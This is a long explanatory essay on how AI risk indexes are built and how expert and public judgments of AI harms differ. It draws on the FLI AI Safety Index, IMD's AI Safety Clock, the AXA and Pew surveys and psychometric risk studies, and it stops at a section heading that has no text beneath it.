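# Combining expert and public judgments in one AI risk index

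## What an AI risk index is and which ones exist

An AI risk index is a score or ranking of the harms that artificial intelligence (AI) may cause, computed from several separate measurements. Statisticians call this a composite indicator. The Human Development Index, for example, uses a formula to combine figures on health, schooling and income, because no instrument measures human development directly. Compilers of an AI risk index have poorer data. A road-safety agency can count crashes, but many of the harms people fear from AI are new, rare or have never happened. The compilers therefore rely mostly on people's judgments, and they have to decide whose judgments to include.

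### The basic terms

A harm is a specific bad outcome that AI causes or helps to cause, such as criminals cloning a voice to empty a pensioner's bank account, or a faulty control system blacking out a city. "AI and big data" is a topic rather than a harm, and two people who rate it may have different outcomes in mind.

Raters can judge a harm's likelihood and its severity. Likelihood is the probability that the harm occurs within a stated period. The period matters because a harm with a 2% chance of occurring in any one year has about an 18% chance of occurring within ten, if the years are independent. Severity is how bad the harm would be if it occurred, on a scale with defined levels, so that a 4 means, for example, "more than a thousand deaths" to every rater. Voice-cloning fraud is likely but does limited harm in each case, while a pandemic engineered with AI's help is much less likely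 but could kill millions. People who answer the single question "how worried are you?" combine likelihood and severity in one answer, and no later analysis can separate them.

An expert rating is a judgment of a harm by someone chosen for their knowledge of AI or its risks. A public rating is a judgment by someone not chosen for such knowledge, also known as a lay rater. A machine-learning engineer who turns up in a random sample of adults therefore gives a public rating.

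Indexes also differ in what they score. Some rank harms such as fraud, blackouts and pandemics, while others rank AI developers by how carefully they handle such dangers. The second kind is easily mistaken for the first, but the two can move in opposite directions. Every developer might test its systems better this year than last, yet most of the harms could still become more likely because the systems had become much more capable.

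### Seven experts grade nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is an index of companies. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. This fourth edition, published in July 2026, covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek.

Institute staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4) and information sharing (10). "Existential safety" here means preparation for extreme risks from systems that could match or exceed human capabilities. Some indicators are test results, such as a model's score on a safety benchmark. Others concern a company's conduct, such as whether outsiders test a model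 before its release, how the company treats whistleblowers and what military work it takes on. The evidence runs to 3 June 2026 and comes mainly from public documents. Staff used a 35-question survey to fill gaps, and five of the nine companies answered it.

Seven reviewers graded this evidence. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Sharon Li of Wisconsin-Madison, David Krueger of Montreal and Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal are academics who work on machine learning and its safety. Yi Zeng directs a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance, Robert Trager directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth-led advocacy group. Each reviewer graded the nine companies from A to F in the domains that suited the reviewer's expertise, using absolute standards rather than grading the companies relative to one another.

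The institute converts letters to US grade points (an A is 4.0, an F is 0), averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then averages the six domain scores. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, ahead of OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01). Meta had 1.32, Z.ai 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87. The other three, xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33), failed.

OpenAI's score of 2.28 gets two different letter grades, a C in the summary table and a C+ in the results text. The C fits the rest of the table, where the institute seems to round down throughout. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI fell 0.02 short.

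The weights matter more. A weight is the number by which a rating is multiplied before the ratings are added. The institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so reviewers used their own judgment about which ones mattered. The total is a plain average of the six domains, so the four indicators of existential safety count for as much as the ten of information sharing. Anthropic has a D+ in existential safety and a B+ in information sharing. A reader who cares mostly about loss of control over advanced AI would give existential safety much more weight. The top score would then be much lower, though the same companies would probably lead, since no company scored above a D+ in that domain.

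The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the panel agreed. It also acknowledges that companies control most of the evidence, which makes it hard to tell whether a company is doing little or just disclosing little. The index includes no ratings from the public, and it does not estimate how likely or severe a given harm is, which the institute did not set out to do.

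### A clock that IMD staff set

The *AI Safety Clock* from the Swiss business school IMD covers only what IMD calls uncontrolled artificial general intelligence, meaning autonomous AI systems that operate without human oversight and could cause significant harm. Midnight stands for the point at which such systems become dangerous to humanity. IMD borrowed the idea from the Doomsday Clock, which used midnight to stand for nuclear war.

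The clock started in September 2024 at 29 minutes to midnight. A year later IMD (2025) moved it from 24 minutes to 20, the largest single step so far. On 16 March 2026, IMD (2026) moved it to 18 minutes, where it still stood in early September. IMD cited the mainstream business use of AI agents, the adoption of AI by armed forces and operators of critical infrastructure, and the fact that regulation in the United States and Europe had diverged.

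IMD has made the inputs to its clock public in outline. It runs a proprietary dashboard that follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, and its staff add desk research and expert opinion. They assess how sophisticated AI systems are, how autonomously they work and how far they can act on the physical world. They also consider regulation, which can offset these factors and could even move the clock back. IMD's account of its methodology gives no weights and no rule for converting the inputs into a number of minutes. An outsider therefore cannot work out why the developments before September 2025 moved the clock four minutes and those of the next six months only two, when IMD itself calls the pace of model releases in those six months "relentless".

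It is also unclear what a minute measures. In *I Launched the AI Safety Clock*, an article for TIME, the clock's founder, Michael Wade, took the original 29 minutes to mean that the world was "about halfway there". That makes the full scale an hour, so 18 minutes would be 70% of the way. But IMD says that it does not claim to predict uncontrolled AI, and that the clock's numbers are meant to show trends and start discussions. Given that, it seems fairest to treat the clock as a way of getting attention for a body of monitoring work, and it can't be used to compare this harm with another.

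### Two groups, two rankings: the AXA survey

General risk surveys, which cover AI as one risk among many, come closer to an index of harms. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) draws on more than 1,300 experts, who judged risks for the current year, the period to 2028 and the decade to 2036. For its *Global Risk Report*, the United Nations asked 1,300 "stakeholders" in 155 countries about 28 risks and found that concern about AI and other frontier technologies had risen sharply. Both organisations chose respondents for their position or knowledge.

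The French insurer AXA also asks the public, and its annual survey is the nearest thing to a two-group index that covers AI. The polling company Ipsos runs it online. According to AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2025), respondents in both groups saw the same list of 25 risks between 14 May and 19 June 2025 and picked the five with the greatest potential impact over the next five to ten years. A first choice earned a risk five points, a second choice four, and so on down to one. Ipsos added up the points for each group separately, and AXA printed the two top-ten lists side by side.

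This format is quick to answer and works in any language, but the scores don't distinguish strong concern among a few people from milder concern among many. A risk that 10% of respondents put first, and nobody else picks, earns as many points as one that half of them put fifth. Respondents also don't rate likelihood and severity separately. Because ranks are relative, AI can rise either because people worry more about AI or because they worry less about something else.

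In AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2026), experts ranked AI and big data first, ahead of climate change, for the first time in the survey's thirteen years. The public still ranked climate change first, with AI second. Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026), published on 15 October, gives the earlier rankings for comparison.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3,595 in 57 countries | 4,345 in 62 countries and regions |
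| Members of the public | 23,000 in 18 countries | 24,000 in 19 countries |
| Risks on the list | 25 | 20 |
| Rank of AI among experts | 4th | 1st |
| Rank of AI among the public | 7th | 2nd |

Part of that climb may come from changes to the list itself. AXA's new list is five entries shorter and includes a new one, social fragmentation, so about six of the old entries must have been dropped or merged. The 2025 list had several entries closely related to AI, including "risks related to smart and autonomous systems", "ethical risks regarding the use of technology" and "disruptive technologies". Respondents concerned about AI could spread their points over all of these. If some of them disappeared, their points would probably have gone to "AI and big data". This probably doesn't explain the whole change, since AI developed quickly over the year and the public had already moved it up three places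 in 2025. Still, ranks from two different lists are weak evidence of how much opinion shifted.

Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2025* (2025) calls its expert respondents "risk experts". In that year, 82% of them worked at AXA, mainly in risk management, and the other 18% came from the company's professional networks, mostly in financial services. A footnote adds that all staff count as experts, whether or not they have expertise in a specific area. The respondents were not chosen for knowledge of AI, so by the definition above their answers are not expert ratings of AI harms. Their answers show what an insurance company's workforce worries about, which is worth knowing because these people think about risk for a living.

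The public sample is better. Ipsos made it representative of each country's population by age, gender and occupation. But the national samples differ in size, with 5,000 respondents in the United States, 2,000 in Germany and 1,000 in every other place, including China, in 2025. "The public" in the global ranking is therefore a mixture that matches no actual population, and the mixture changes between editions as countries are added or dropped.

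Still, asking both groups the same question is useful because it shows where they differ. In 2025 their top tens shared only six risks. The experts' list also included natural resources, macroeconomic risks, energy and demographics, while the public's included terrorism and new security threats, pollution, pandemics and chronic illness. The groups can also rank a risk similarly but disagree about other aspects of it. In the 2026 edition both put climate change in their top two, but 30% of the public and only 13% of the experts thought the authorities were well prepared for it. Ipsos found that even fewer of the experts who ranked AI among their top risks thought the authorities were well prepared for it, at 9% overall and 3% in Europe.

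### Nobody seems to have merged the two

AXA does not combine its expert and public rankings. No known AI index merges expert and public ratings into one number, though a small or recent one could exist. A Delphi study from MIT, in which experts rate AI risks anonymously over several rounds, could supply the expert ratings for such an index. AI Harmonics, a method for scoring AI harms from judgments of their severity, offers some of the arithmetic.

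AXA's own figures show why the last step is awkward. In 2026 the experts ranked AI first and climate change second, and the public ranked them the other way round. Averaging the two ranks gives each risk 1.5, so whichever group gets even slightly more weight determines the top risk. The survey data can't settle which weighting is right. Pooling all the respondents would also impose a weighting, based on sample size. In 2025 the public made up 23,000 of the 26,595 respondents, and since every respondent allocates the same fifteen points, the public would have had 86% of the weight in a pooled ranking.

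One reason to publish a single number is to attract attention. Few people will read a table of 160 figures, which is what forty harms produce when two groups each rate likelihood and severity. IMD chose a clock face because the public had noticed the Doomsday Clock. Another reason is that people with limited budgets have to rank harms. A regulator who can staff two new teams this year needs to know which two problems come first, and if no published index combines the evidence, the regulator will combine it privately, with weights that nobody else sees. An index can also show change over time, provided that its compilers keep the method the same. The Future of Life Institute carried over 35 of its 37 indicators from the previous edition for this purpose. Even so, the two new indicators, which cover safety incidents and military work, may have contributed to xAI's fall from a D to an F overall,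 because they belong to the current-harms domain, where the company received an F.

Anyone who publishes such an index should tell readers the exact wording of each harm, the period raters had in mind, how the experts were found, and which population the public sample represents. When the index changes, its compilers should be able to say how much it would have changed if the list of harms, the panel and the mix of countries had stayed the same. Some critics of composite indicators would publish only the parts. Compilers who do publish a total must at least state and defend the weight they gave to each group, because in a case like AI against climate change the weight alone determines the result.

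## How experts and the public differ when they rate risks

In AXA's survey, experts and the public ranked the same risks in different orders. Psychologists have studied such differences since the 1970s, and much of what people now believe about them comes from a few studies in which Americans rated hazards such as handguns and nuclear power. Those studies plausibly explain why the two groups might disagree, but they are much weaker evidence that experts are more accurate, which matters when deciding how much weight to give each group.

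### Thirty hazards and nine qualities

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed that a society's behaviour reveals how much risk it accepts. He assumed that trial and error had already balanced risks and benefits. From data on both, he concluded that people tolerate about a thousand times more risk from voluntary activities such as skiing than from involuntary hazards such as food preservatives. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978) instead asked people directly. Their 76 participants came from the League of Women Voters, a US civic organisation, and rated 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power.

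Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the procedure in 2013 and describe it in detail in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016). Some participants ranked the 30 items by risk of death, and others ranked them by benefit to society. They gave the lowest item a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a 20 meant twice the risk or benefit. Everyone then said how much safer each item would have to be to become acceptable, or how much riskier it could be and still be acceptable.

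Finally, they rated every item from 1 to 7 on nine qualities: whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon it does harm, how well those exposed understand it, how well scientists understand it, how far personal skill can avert it, how new it is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, how much gut-level dread it arouses, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal. Researchers call this method the psychometric approach.

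The nine qualities overlap. For example, people tend to see voluntary risks as also controllable and well understood. Factor analysis shows how many separate things the nine scales measure. It uses the correlations between the scales across the 30 items to find a weighted sum of the scales, called a factor, that accounts for as much of their variation as possible. A second factor, uncorrelated with the first, accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible.

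A scale's loading is its correlation with a factor. If each of the nine scales has a variance of one, the total variance is nine, and the variance a factor explains is the sum of its squared loadings. In the 2013 data, the sums for the two factors were 4.23 and 3.31, or 47% and 37% of the total. A third factor would have added only 6%.

One of the two factors is roughly how unknown a risk is. It goes with poor understanding among the people exposed (a loading of 0.98), newness (0.88), poor scientific understanding (0.85) and delayed harm (0.83), ignoring signs, which depend on the direction of each scale. The other factor is dread, which goes with gut reaction (0.90), lack of control (0.88) and deaths in large numbers (0.85). Slovic used the names "unknown risk" and "dread risk" in a 1987 review in *Science*, and they are still used. In the original data, however, the dread scale loaded about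 equally on both factors (0.67 and 0.60).

The 2013 participants were 75 Americans from an online labour market. They ranked the items' risks in much the same order as the League members had, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean an identical order). Handguns came first and nuclear power second. Nuclear power had become more familiar, though. In 1978 it stood far apart from the other items on both factors, but in 2013 it ranked only tenth on the unknown factor.

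In 2013, items that people dreaded more got higher risk ratings, but items that scored higher on the unknown factor got lower ones. The second result contradicts a common summary of this research, which is that people fear whatever they dread and whatever they don't understand. The choice of items may explain this, because the least understood ones included food colouring and preservatives, which few people consider deadly. Newer items did get higher risk ratings once Fox-Glassman and Weber had controlled for the other eight qualities. These results don't show that the public rates AI harms highly because AI is unfamiliar, and AI was not on the list.

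### Why nuclear power came first

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (*Rating the Risks*, 1979) compared how four groups rated the risks of the same 30 items: members of the League of Women Voters, students, members of the Active Club (business and professional people who do community service) and risk experts. The League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest. The experts ranked it 20th, well below surgery, X-rays and swimming. The Active Club ranked it eighth, so a researcher who had surveyed only that club would have reported a much smaller difference between experts and the public.

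The researchers then compared the ratings with technical estimates of annual deaths, which they found for 25 of the 30 items. Some estimates came from good statistics and others, including those for nuclear power, from uncertain inference. The experts' ratings followed the estimates closely. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, cite the researchers' 1985 account, which gives correlations of 0.92 for the experts and between 0.50 and 0.62 for the three lay groups.

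Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that lay people, when asked for the number of yearly deaths from a hazard, give figures somewhat like the technical ones. When asked about "risk", they also consider other things, such as the potential for catastrophe and the threat to future generations. The experts seem to have taken "risk" to mean yearly deaths. Part of the disagreement between the two groups was therefore about what the word means, and better information about deaths would not have removed that part.

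Experts and the public also differed about facts. In *Rating the Risks*, lay people estimated how many times worse than average a disastrous year would be. For nuclear power, almost 40% expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year was disastrous, and over a quarter expected 100,000 or more. The Reactor Safety Study, the technical analysis of the time, estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, and that the odds against it happening in the next year, with 100 reactors running, were about two million to one.

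At those odds, 3,300 deaths average out to less than 0.002 a year, and 100,000 deaths to only 0.05. A rater who thinks in yearly averages could ignore the difference between the two death tolls, but that difference matters most to a rater who cares mainly about the worst case. The same problem arises with AI harms that are unlikely but could kill very many people, such as an engineered pandemic.

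### The EPA compares its own list with the polls

In 1986 the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Lee Thomas, commissioned a comparison of the risks from 31 environmental problems. About 75 of the agency's managers and experts considered four kinds of risk: cancer, other harm to health, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare effects" such as damage to materials. They roughly ranked the problems on each kind and did not try to add the four together.

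Frederick Allen, a member of the task force, compared the results with polls that the Roper Organization took between 1984 and 1986. His article in the EPA Journal (1987) reports that the task force and the public agreed on some risks, such as outdoor air pollution, and differed widely on others.

| Problem | EPA staff | Public (rank of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical waste disposal | medium to low | 1st |
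| Chemical plant accidents | medium to low | 3rd |
| Outdoor air pollution | high to medium | 4th |
| Pesticides on food | high to medium | 7th |
| Indoor air pollution | high for health | 10th |
| Chemicals in consumer products | high for health | 11th |
| Global warming | high for ecosystems and welfare | 15th |

Allen's first explanation was that the public had less information, and he noted that some findings had surprised the experts. But he also thought the two groups had answered different questions. The task force chose not to consider whether a risk was voluntary, familiar or controllable, and it looked at national totals. Hazardous waste can be very dangerous in certain places, but relatively few people live near enough to suffer direct harm, so its national total was modest.

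The poll respondents seem to have understood this. While 76% of them called chemical waste disposal a most serious problem, only 16% thought toxic waste was close enough to their homes to threaten their own health. Many were evidently objecting to a risk that other people faced, perhaps because a company had imposed it on them, or because polluted groundwater can stay polluted for a very long time. Better figures on exposure might not have changed the respondents' minds.

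The staff's ranking of global warming looks better in hindsight than the public's. Allen suggested that the public ranked it last because its effects lay far in the future, it had many causes and few people had heard of it. He predicted that the ranking would rise as more people learned about it. By 2026, the public ranked climate change first in AXA's survey. A low public rating can therefore mean that a harm is unfamiliar, which is a good reason to look closely at AI harms that experts rate highly and the public doesn't.

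Allen also found that the EPA's priorities, and the laws behind them, matched public opinion more closely than they matched its own staff's estimates of risk. An agency that answers to voters may have good reasons for that. Allen asked whether the government should spend its money where it would reduce the most harm or where people were most upset, and did not claim to have an answer. People who decide how much weight an index gives to experts and to the public are answering that question, even if they never discuss it.

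### How good is the evidence?

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed the nine empirical studies that had compared experts with the public by then. They found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public or more accurately.

Critics make a strong case against the best-known study. It had only 15 experts, and no one is an expert on all the risks they rated, which included mountain climbing, nuclear power and spray cans. The researchers asked participants to rate "risk" without saying that the answers would be checked against death rates. If lay participants took "risk" to mean more than deaths, their ratings' lower correlation with death rates shows only that they answered a broader question, not that they knew less than the experts.

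The direction of the difference also varied between studies. Wright and colleagues point out that the 15 experts rated 26 of the 30 items as riskier than each lay group did, whereas in most later studies experts saw less risk than the public. The scale may partly explain this. Each rater gave the least risky item a 10 and could score the others as high as they liked, and the experts used a much wider range of numbers. A rater who spreads the items further apart will give most of them higher scores, without necessarily being more worried about any of them.

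The later studies used real specialists, such as toxicologists judging chemicals and nuclear scientists judging a waste repository, but specialists differ from the general population in more than knowledge. Rowe and Wright note that social and demographic factors also correlate with risk ratings. If an expert panel is mostly well-paid men, and well-paid men generally see less risk than other people, the panel would rate risks lower than the public even if expertise had no effect.

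The same researchers then tested accuracy in *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002), where they asked life-insurance underwriters and university students to judge potentially lethal events. Both groups put the events in roughly the right order but overestimated how likely and how lethal they were. The students' direct estimates were no worse than the underwriters'. The underwriters were better at estimating how many times more deaths one event caused than another, but both groups made these ratios too small.

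Wright and colleagues think underwriters judge risks little better than the public because they rarely find out whether they were right. A policy can run for 25 years, and trainees learn to match their seniors' judgments. US weather forecasters, by contrast, get detailed feedback and give very good probability estimates. The researchers expect experts to do about as badly as everyone else on events that happen rarely or never.

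Their argument applies to some AI harms much more than to others. A bank's fraud team sees new cases every week and can learn from its mistakes, so its estimates of voice-cloning fraud should get more weight than a lay person's. Nobody has had that kind of practice predicting the loss of control over an advanced AI system. Experts may still reason better about it because they know how such systems work and which precautions have failed in tests, but they have no record of accurate forecasts to back their estimates. Giving experts the same weight for every harm on a list ignores this difference.

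In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, Sjöberg (2006) goes further and attacks the model itself. He argues that novelty has little effect on how people see risk, that researchers have measured dread badly, and that the model leaves most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained. He also holds that experts see risks much as the public does, except that they judge the risks they are responsible for managing to be drastically smaller than the public does.

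The exception matters for AI because many of the people who know most about advanced systems work for the companies that build them. The EPA's staff are a partial counterexample. They rated hazardous waste sites lower than the public did, as Sjöberg would expect of people who manage the clean-up, but they rated pesticides, which they also regulated, higher.

Defenders of the psychometric approach can point to the 2013 replication, which again found two factors that together explained 60% of the variation in perceived risk between the 30 items. Sjöberg replies that nearly all replications use the same misleading method, so repeating the result doesn't make it valid. He seems right about the choice of scales, because a questionnaire that asks about only nine qualities can't show whether others also matter.

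The two sides may be talking about different kinds of unexplained variation, because the 60% refers to average ratings. Suppose that differences between hazards account for a fifth of the variation in individual answers, and differences between people account for the rest. If a researcher averages the answers of 75 people, the variation due to differences between people shrinks to a seventy-fifth of its size, and differences between hazards then account for about 95% of what is left. A model could therefore predict the public's average ranking very well but explain little about why one person is more worried than their neighbour. This objection matters less for an index, because an index uses averages.

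In the 1980s, Slovic and colleagues had themselves acknowledged that there is no single way to model how people see risk, and they listed as an open question whether lay people are always the ones in error when they disagree with experts. To critics who complained that their work ignored social processes and the politics of who makes decisions, they replied that knowing how people think about risk can inform policy even if it can't settle it. Rowe and Wright's review doesn't undermine that modest claim, because they were disputing the belief that experts have been shown to be more accurate.

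### Surveys that put both groups in front of AI

Recent surveys about AI have much larger expert samples. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* is one of the clearest comparisons. It reports how US adults and 1,013 AI experts answered the same questions in paired surveys from the summer and autumn of 2024. Among the experts, 47% were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 15% were more concerned than excited. Among the public, 11% were more excited and 51% were more concerned.

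The answers on specific harms look different. The table shows the share of each group that was extremely or very concerned about each harm, and the expert-public gap, which is the public rating minus the expert rating on the same scale.

| Concern | Public | Experts | Expert-public gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of jobs | 56% | 25% | +31 points |
| Loss of human connection | 57% | 37% | +20 points |
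| Bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| Inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% | −4 points |

The experts were about as worried as the public about faults in what AI systems produce, but far less worried about what AI might do to work and relationships. Knowledge of the technology probably helps more in judging the first kind of harm than the second, since a machine-learning researcher has no special training in labour economics. The experts' own prospects may also have influenced their views, as 76% of them expected AI to benefit them personally more than harm them, compared with 24% of the public.

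These figures also allow a rough check on Rowe and Wright's point about demographics. Among the experts, 53% of men but only 30% of women were more excited than concerned, and the overall figure of 47% implies that about three quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the expert figure would have been about 42%, still far above the public's 11%. Gender therefore accounts for only a small part of this difference, though income and education could account for more.

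Experts' answers also seem to depend on who employs them. In the Pew Research Center data, 60% of the experts at universities had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. This fits Sjöberg's exception, although confidence in companies is not a rating of a harm. The size of an expert-public gap therefore depends on where the compilers found their experts.

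O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed a still larger group. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers and received 4,260 usable responses, 77% of them from people at universities or research organisations. They took some of their questions from 2023 surveys of the UK public to compare researchers' answers with the public's.

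The stated response rate of 7.6% matches the number of people who started the survey, but usable answers came to only 4.3% of the invitations. Those who replied may well have had stronger opinions than those who didn't. The comparison is also between researchers from 92 countries and the UK public, though the UK-based researchers did not differ much from the other researchers.

The gap was again widest on benefits. Only 9% of the researchers thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the UK public. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. The two groups were much closer on harms. When they were asked to pick negative effects from a list, the top three choices for both were disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse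 customer service, while the researchers' was less social interaction.

Another survey, by Bao and colleagues, had similar results. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, the 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public fell into groups based on how they saw risks and benefits. About 41% of the scientists were "ambivalent", seeing both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Under 10% of the scientists were "sceptical", compared with 25% of the public. If sceptics are people who see high risks and low benefits, as the name suggests, then about half of each sample saw high risks (50% of scientists and 47% of the public). Unlike the public, most of the scientists who saw high risks also expected large benefits.

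A question such as "how do you feel about AI in hiring?" collects views about benefits as well as harm, so it will tend to show a wide gap between experts and the public even where they agree about the harm. An index of harms needs views about harm alone.

### How risks and benefits add up to a judgment

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, surveyed 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public in Germany about 71 short scenarios. Some scenarios are plainly good or bad, such as AI that creates many jobs or AI that considers humans a threat, and others are harder to classify. Each participant used six-point scales to rate a random 15 scenarios on how likely each was within ten years, how risky it was for them personally, how harmful it was to society, how useful it was, and how positive or negative it was overall.

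On average, the experts considered the scenarios more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did, and felt more positive about them. Risk counted half as much as benefit in the public's overall judgment, and a third as much as benefit in the experts'.

Suppose, as an invented example, that both groups agree a scenario has a benefit of 30 and a risk of 60 on the same scale. If an overall judgment is the benefit minus the weighted risk, the public's is 30 − (½ × 60) = 0 and the experts' is 30 − (⅓ × 60) = 10. The experts are in favour and the public is undecided, although they agree on the benefit and the risk. They differ here in how much a given risk matters to them, and the experts' weight of ⅓ is not obviously more correct than the public's ½.

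The risk figures cover only personal risk. The researchers also asked about harm to society, but they dropped that question because the answers correlated so strongly with those about personal risk. A strong correlation means that the scenarios came out in much the same order on both questions, but answers to one could still be higher than answers to the other. An AI academic with a secure job could reasonably say that mass unemployment poses little risk to them personally and still consider it a disaster for the country. Some of the difference in perceived risk between experts and the public may therefore come from their different circumstances.

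Results for single scenarios are also much less certain for the experts than for the public. Each person rated 15 of the 71 scenarios, which gives about 25 ratings per scenario from the 119 experts and about 235 from the 1,110 members of the public. If ratings on the six-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.4, which is a reasonable guess, the margin of error for a scenario's average rating is about ±0.55 points for the experts and ±0.18 for the public. A comparison over all 71 scenarios is fairly safe, but a half-point gap between the two groups on a single scenario could easily be chance.

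### Extinction, and the date of a survey

The surveys seem to disagree most about existential risk, meaning a threat to the survival or future of humanity. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI, only 3% named existential risk, fewer than mentioned malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%). In September 2026, the London firm Public First polled 2,064 US adults for Politico about the risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called this almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate.

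The experts and the public answered different questions, so it would be wrong to report this as a 60-point gap between them. The researchers named a single top worry, and a researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance could still write "misinformation" because it is already happening. The poll respondents rated one risk that the pollster had chosen. An index needs a numerical probability over a stated period, and neither question asked for one. "Eventually" is not a stated period, and "moderate" might mean 5% to one person and 40% to another.

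The 3% also depends on how the researchers sorted the answers. They put another 4% in a separate category for worries about alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems act on human values and stay under human control. Some of those people were probably worried about catastrophe too. Together the two categories would come to as much as 7%, the same as jobs, or less if some people were counted in both.

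The poll was also taken later than the researchers' survey, which dates from the summer of 2024. By the time of the poll, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had called for slower development of advanced AI, and newspapers had widely reported their warnings. About half of the respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction are sincere, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. A pause in development was favored by 48%, and 31% wanted development to continue. The researchers might also answer quite differently if they were surveyed again now.

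We can't tell from a single poll how quickly opinion moved that September, but other figures suggest that public ratings can shift a good deal within a year or two. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of US adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from about 40% in 2022 to about half in 2023 and stayed there in 2024. AI also rose in AXA's public ranking between 2025 and 2026, although the list of risks had changed. If an index compares the public's answers from autumn 2026 with experts' answers from summer 2024, part of the gap will be due to when the two groups were asked.

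## Deciding what to ask experts and what to ask the public

In most of the surveys described so far, experts and the public answered the same questions, and a single answer often combined how likely a harm is, how many people it would affect and how much that matters. Compilers of an index can instead ask each group about the part it is better placed to judge. Experts can estimate how likely and how large each harm is, while the public decides how much each kind of harm counts. The public can also set a tolerable level of risk, and experts can estimate how far the actual risk is from it. Or the public can choose which harms go on the list and leave the scoring to experts. An index can use more than one of these approaches.

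### The same question for both groups

Measuring the gap between expert and public judgments requires asking both groups the same questions, but then everyone has to answer questions that only some of them know much about. Most adults have little basis for estimating the probability that AI helps someone cause a pandemic by 2035. A virologist has a better basis, but no special authority on whether losing a job is worse than losing one's privacy.

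Experts and the public also have to be asked the same question, which is harder than it sounds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event on how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, using a question adapted from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The AI researchers' median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. Before the event, the audience's median was in the 40–60% range and its mean was 50.5%.

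The Harvard team added the word "unimpeded" in brackets and offered ranges to choose from, whereas the AI researchers had typed in a number. The surveys were also more than two years apart, and people who go to an evening about AI risk are probably more worried than most. The study acknowledges all of this. Nobody can now work out how much each factor contributed to the difference in answers, but the team could have avoided the two changes to the question.

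### Estimates from experts, weights from the public

If experts supply the facts and the public supplies the values, the score of a risk is a sum over the different kinds of harm it can do:

score = Σₖ (expert estimate of harm k × public weight of k)

The expert estimate should already include likelihood, so that a large but improbable harm doesn't count as if it were certain. The weights here apply to kinds of harm and are separate from any weights that compilers give to experts and the public.

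In an invented example, experts give risk 1 a score of 6 for physical harm and 2 for harm to people's rights. They give risk 2 a 3 for physical harm and a 6 for harm to rights.

| Public weights (physical harm, rights) | Risk 1 | Risk 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The experts' estimates are the same in both rows, but the order of the risks reverses. Risk 1 comes first whenever physical harm gets a weight above 4/7, or about 0.57. If the public's weight in surveys is close to that value, the compilers should call the two risks tied.

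A good argument for this division is that no training makes someone an authority on how much bodily safety is worth compared with freedom from surveillance. In a democracy, the people who live with a policy have a claim to decide that. The division is also practical, because experts can revise their estimates every few months as AI systems improve, while the public's weights probably change more slowly. Readers who reject the weights can use their own.

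But the weights mean little unless respondents know what the expert scale covers. If a 10 for rights means that a government cancels an election, each point on that scale is worth far more than if a 10 means that a thousand people are wrongly refused a benefit. Someone asked only "how important are rights?" can't take this into account. It is better to describe the bottom and top of each scale, then ask which scale's change from bottom to top would be worse, and by how much.

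*AI Harmonics* (2025) describes a harm index with an obvious place for such answers. Its users decide how severe it is for a harm to fall on each of nine groups, such as workers, investors or the general public. The paper's own order, with artists at the bottom and the general public at the top, is only an illustration that a survey could replace. The method uses only the order of the groups, which makes the survey easier but loses how far apart they are. Knowing only that the public cares about both kinds of harm would not distinguish the two rows in the example above, and even a ranking of the two weights would not show whether the larger one was 0.55 or 0.7.

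### How disability weights moved from doctors to the public

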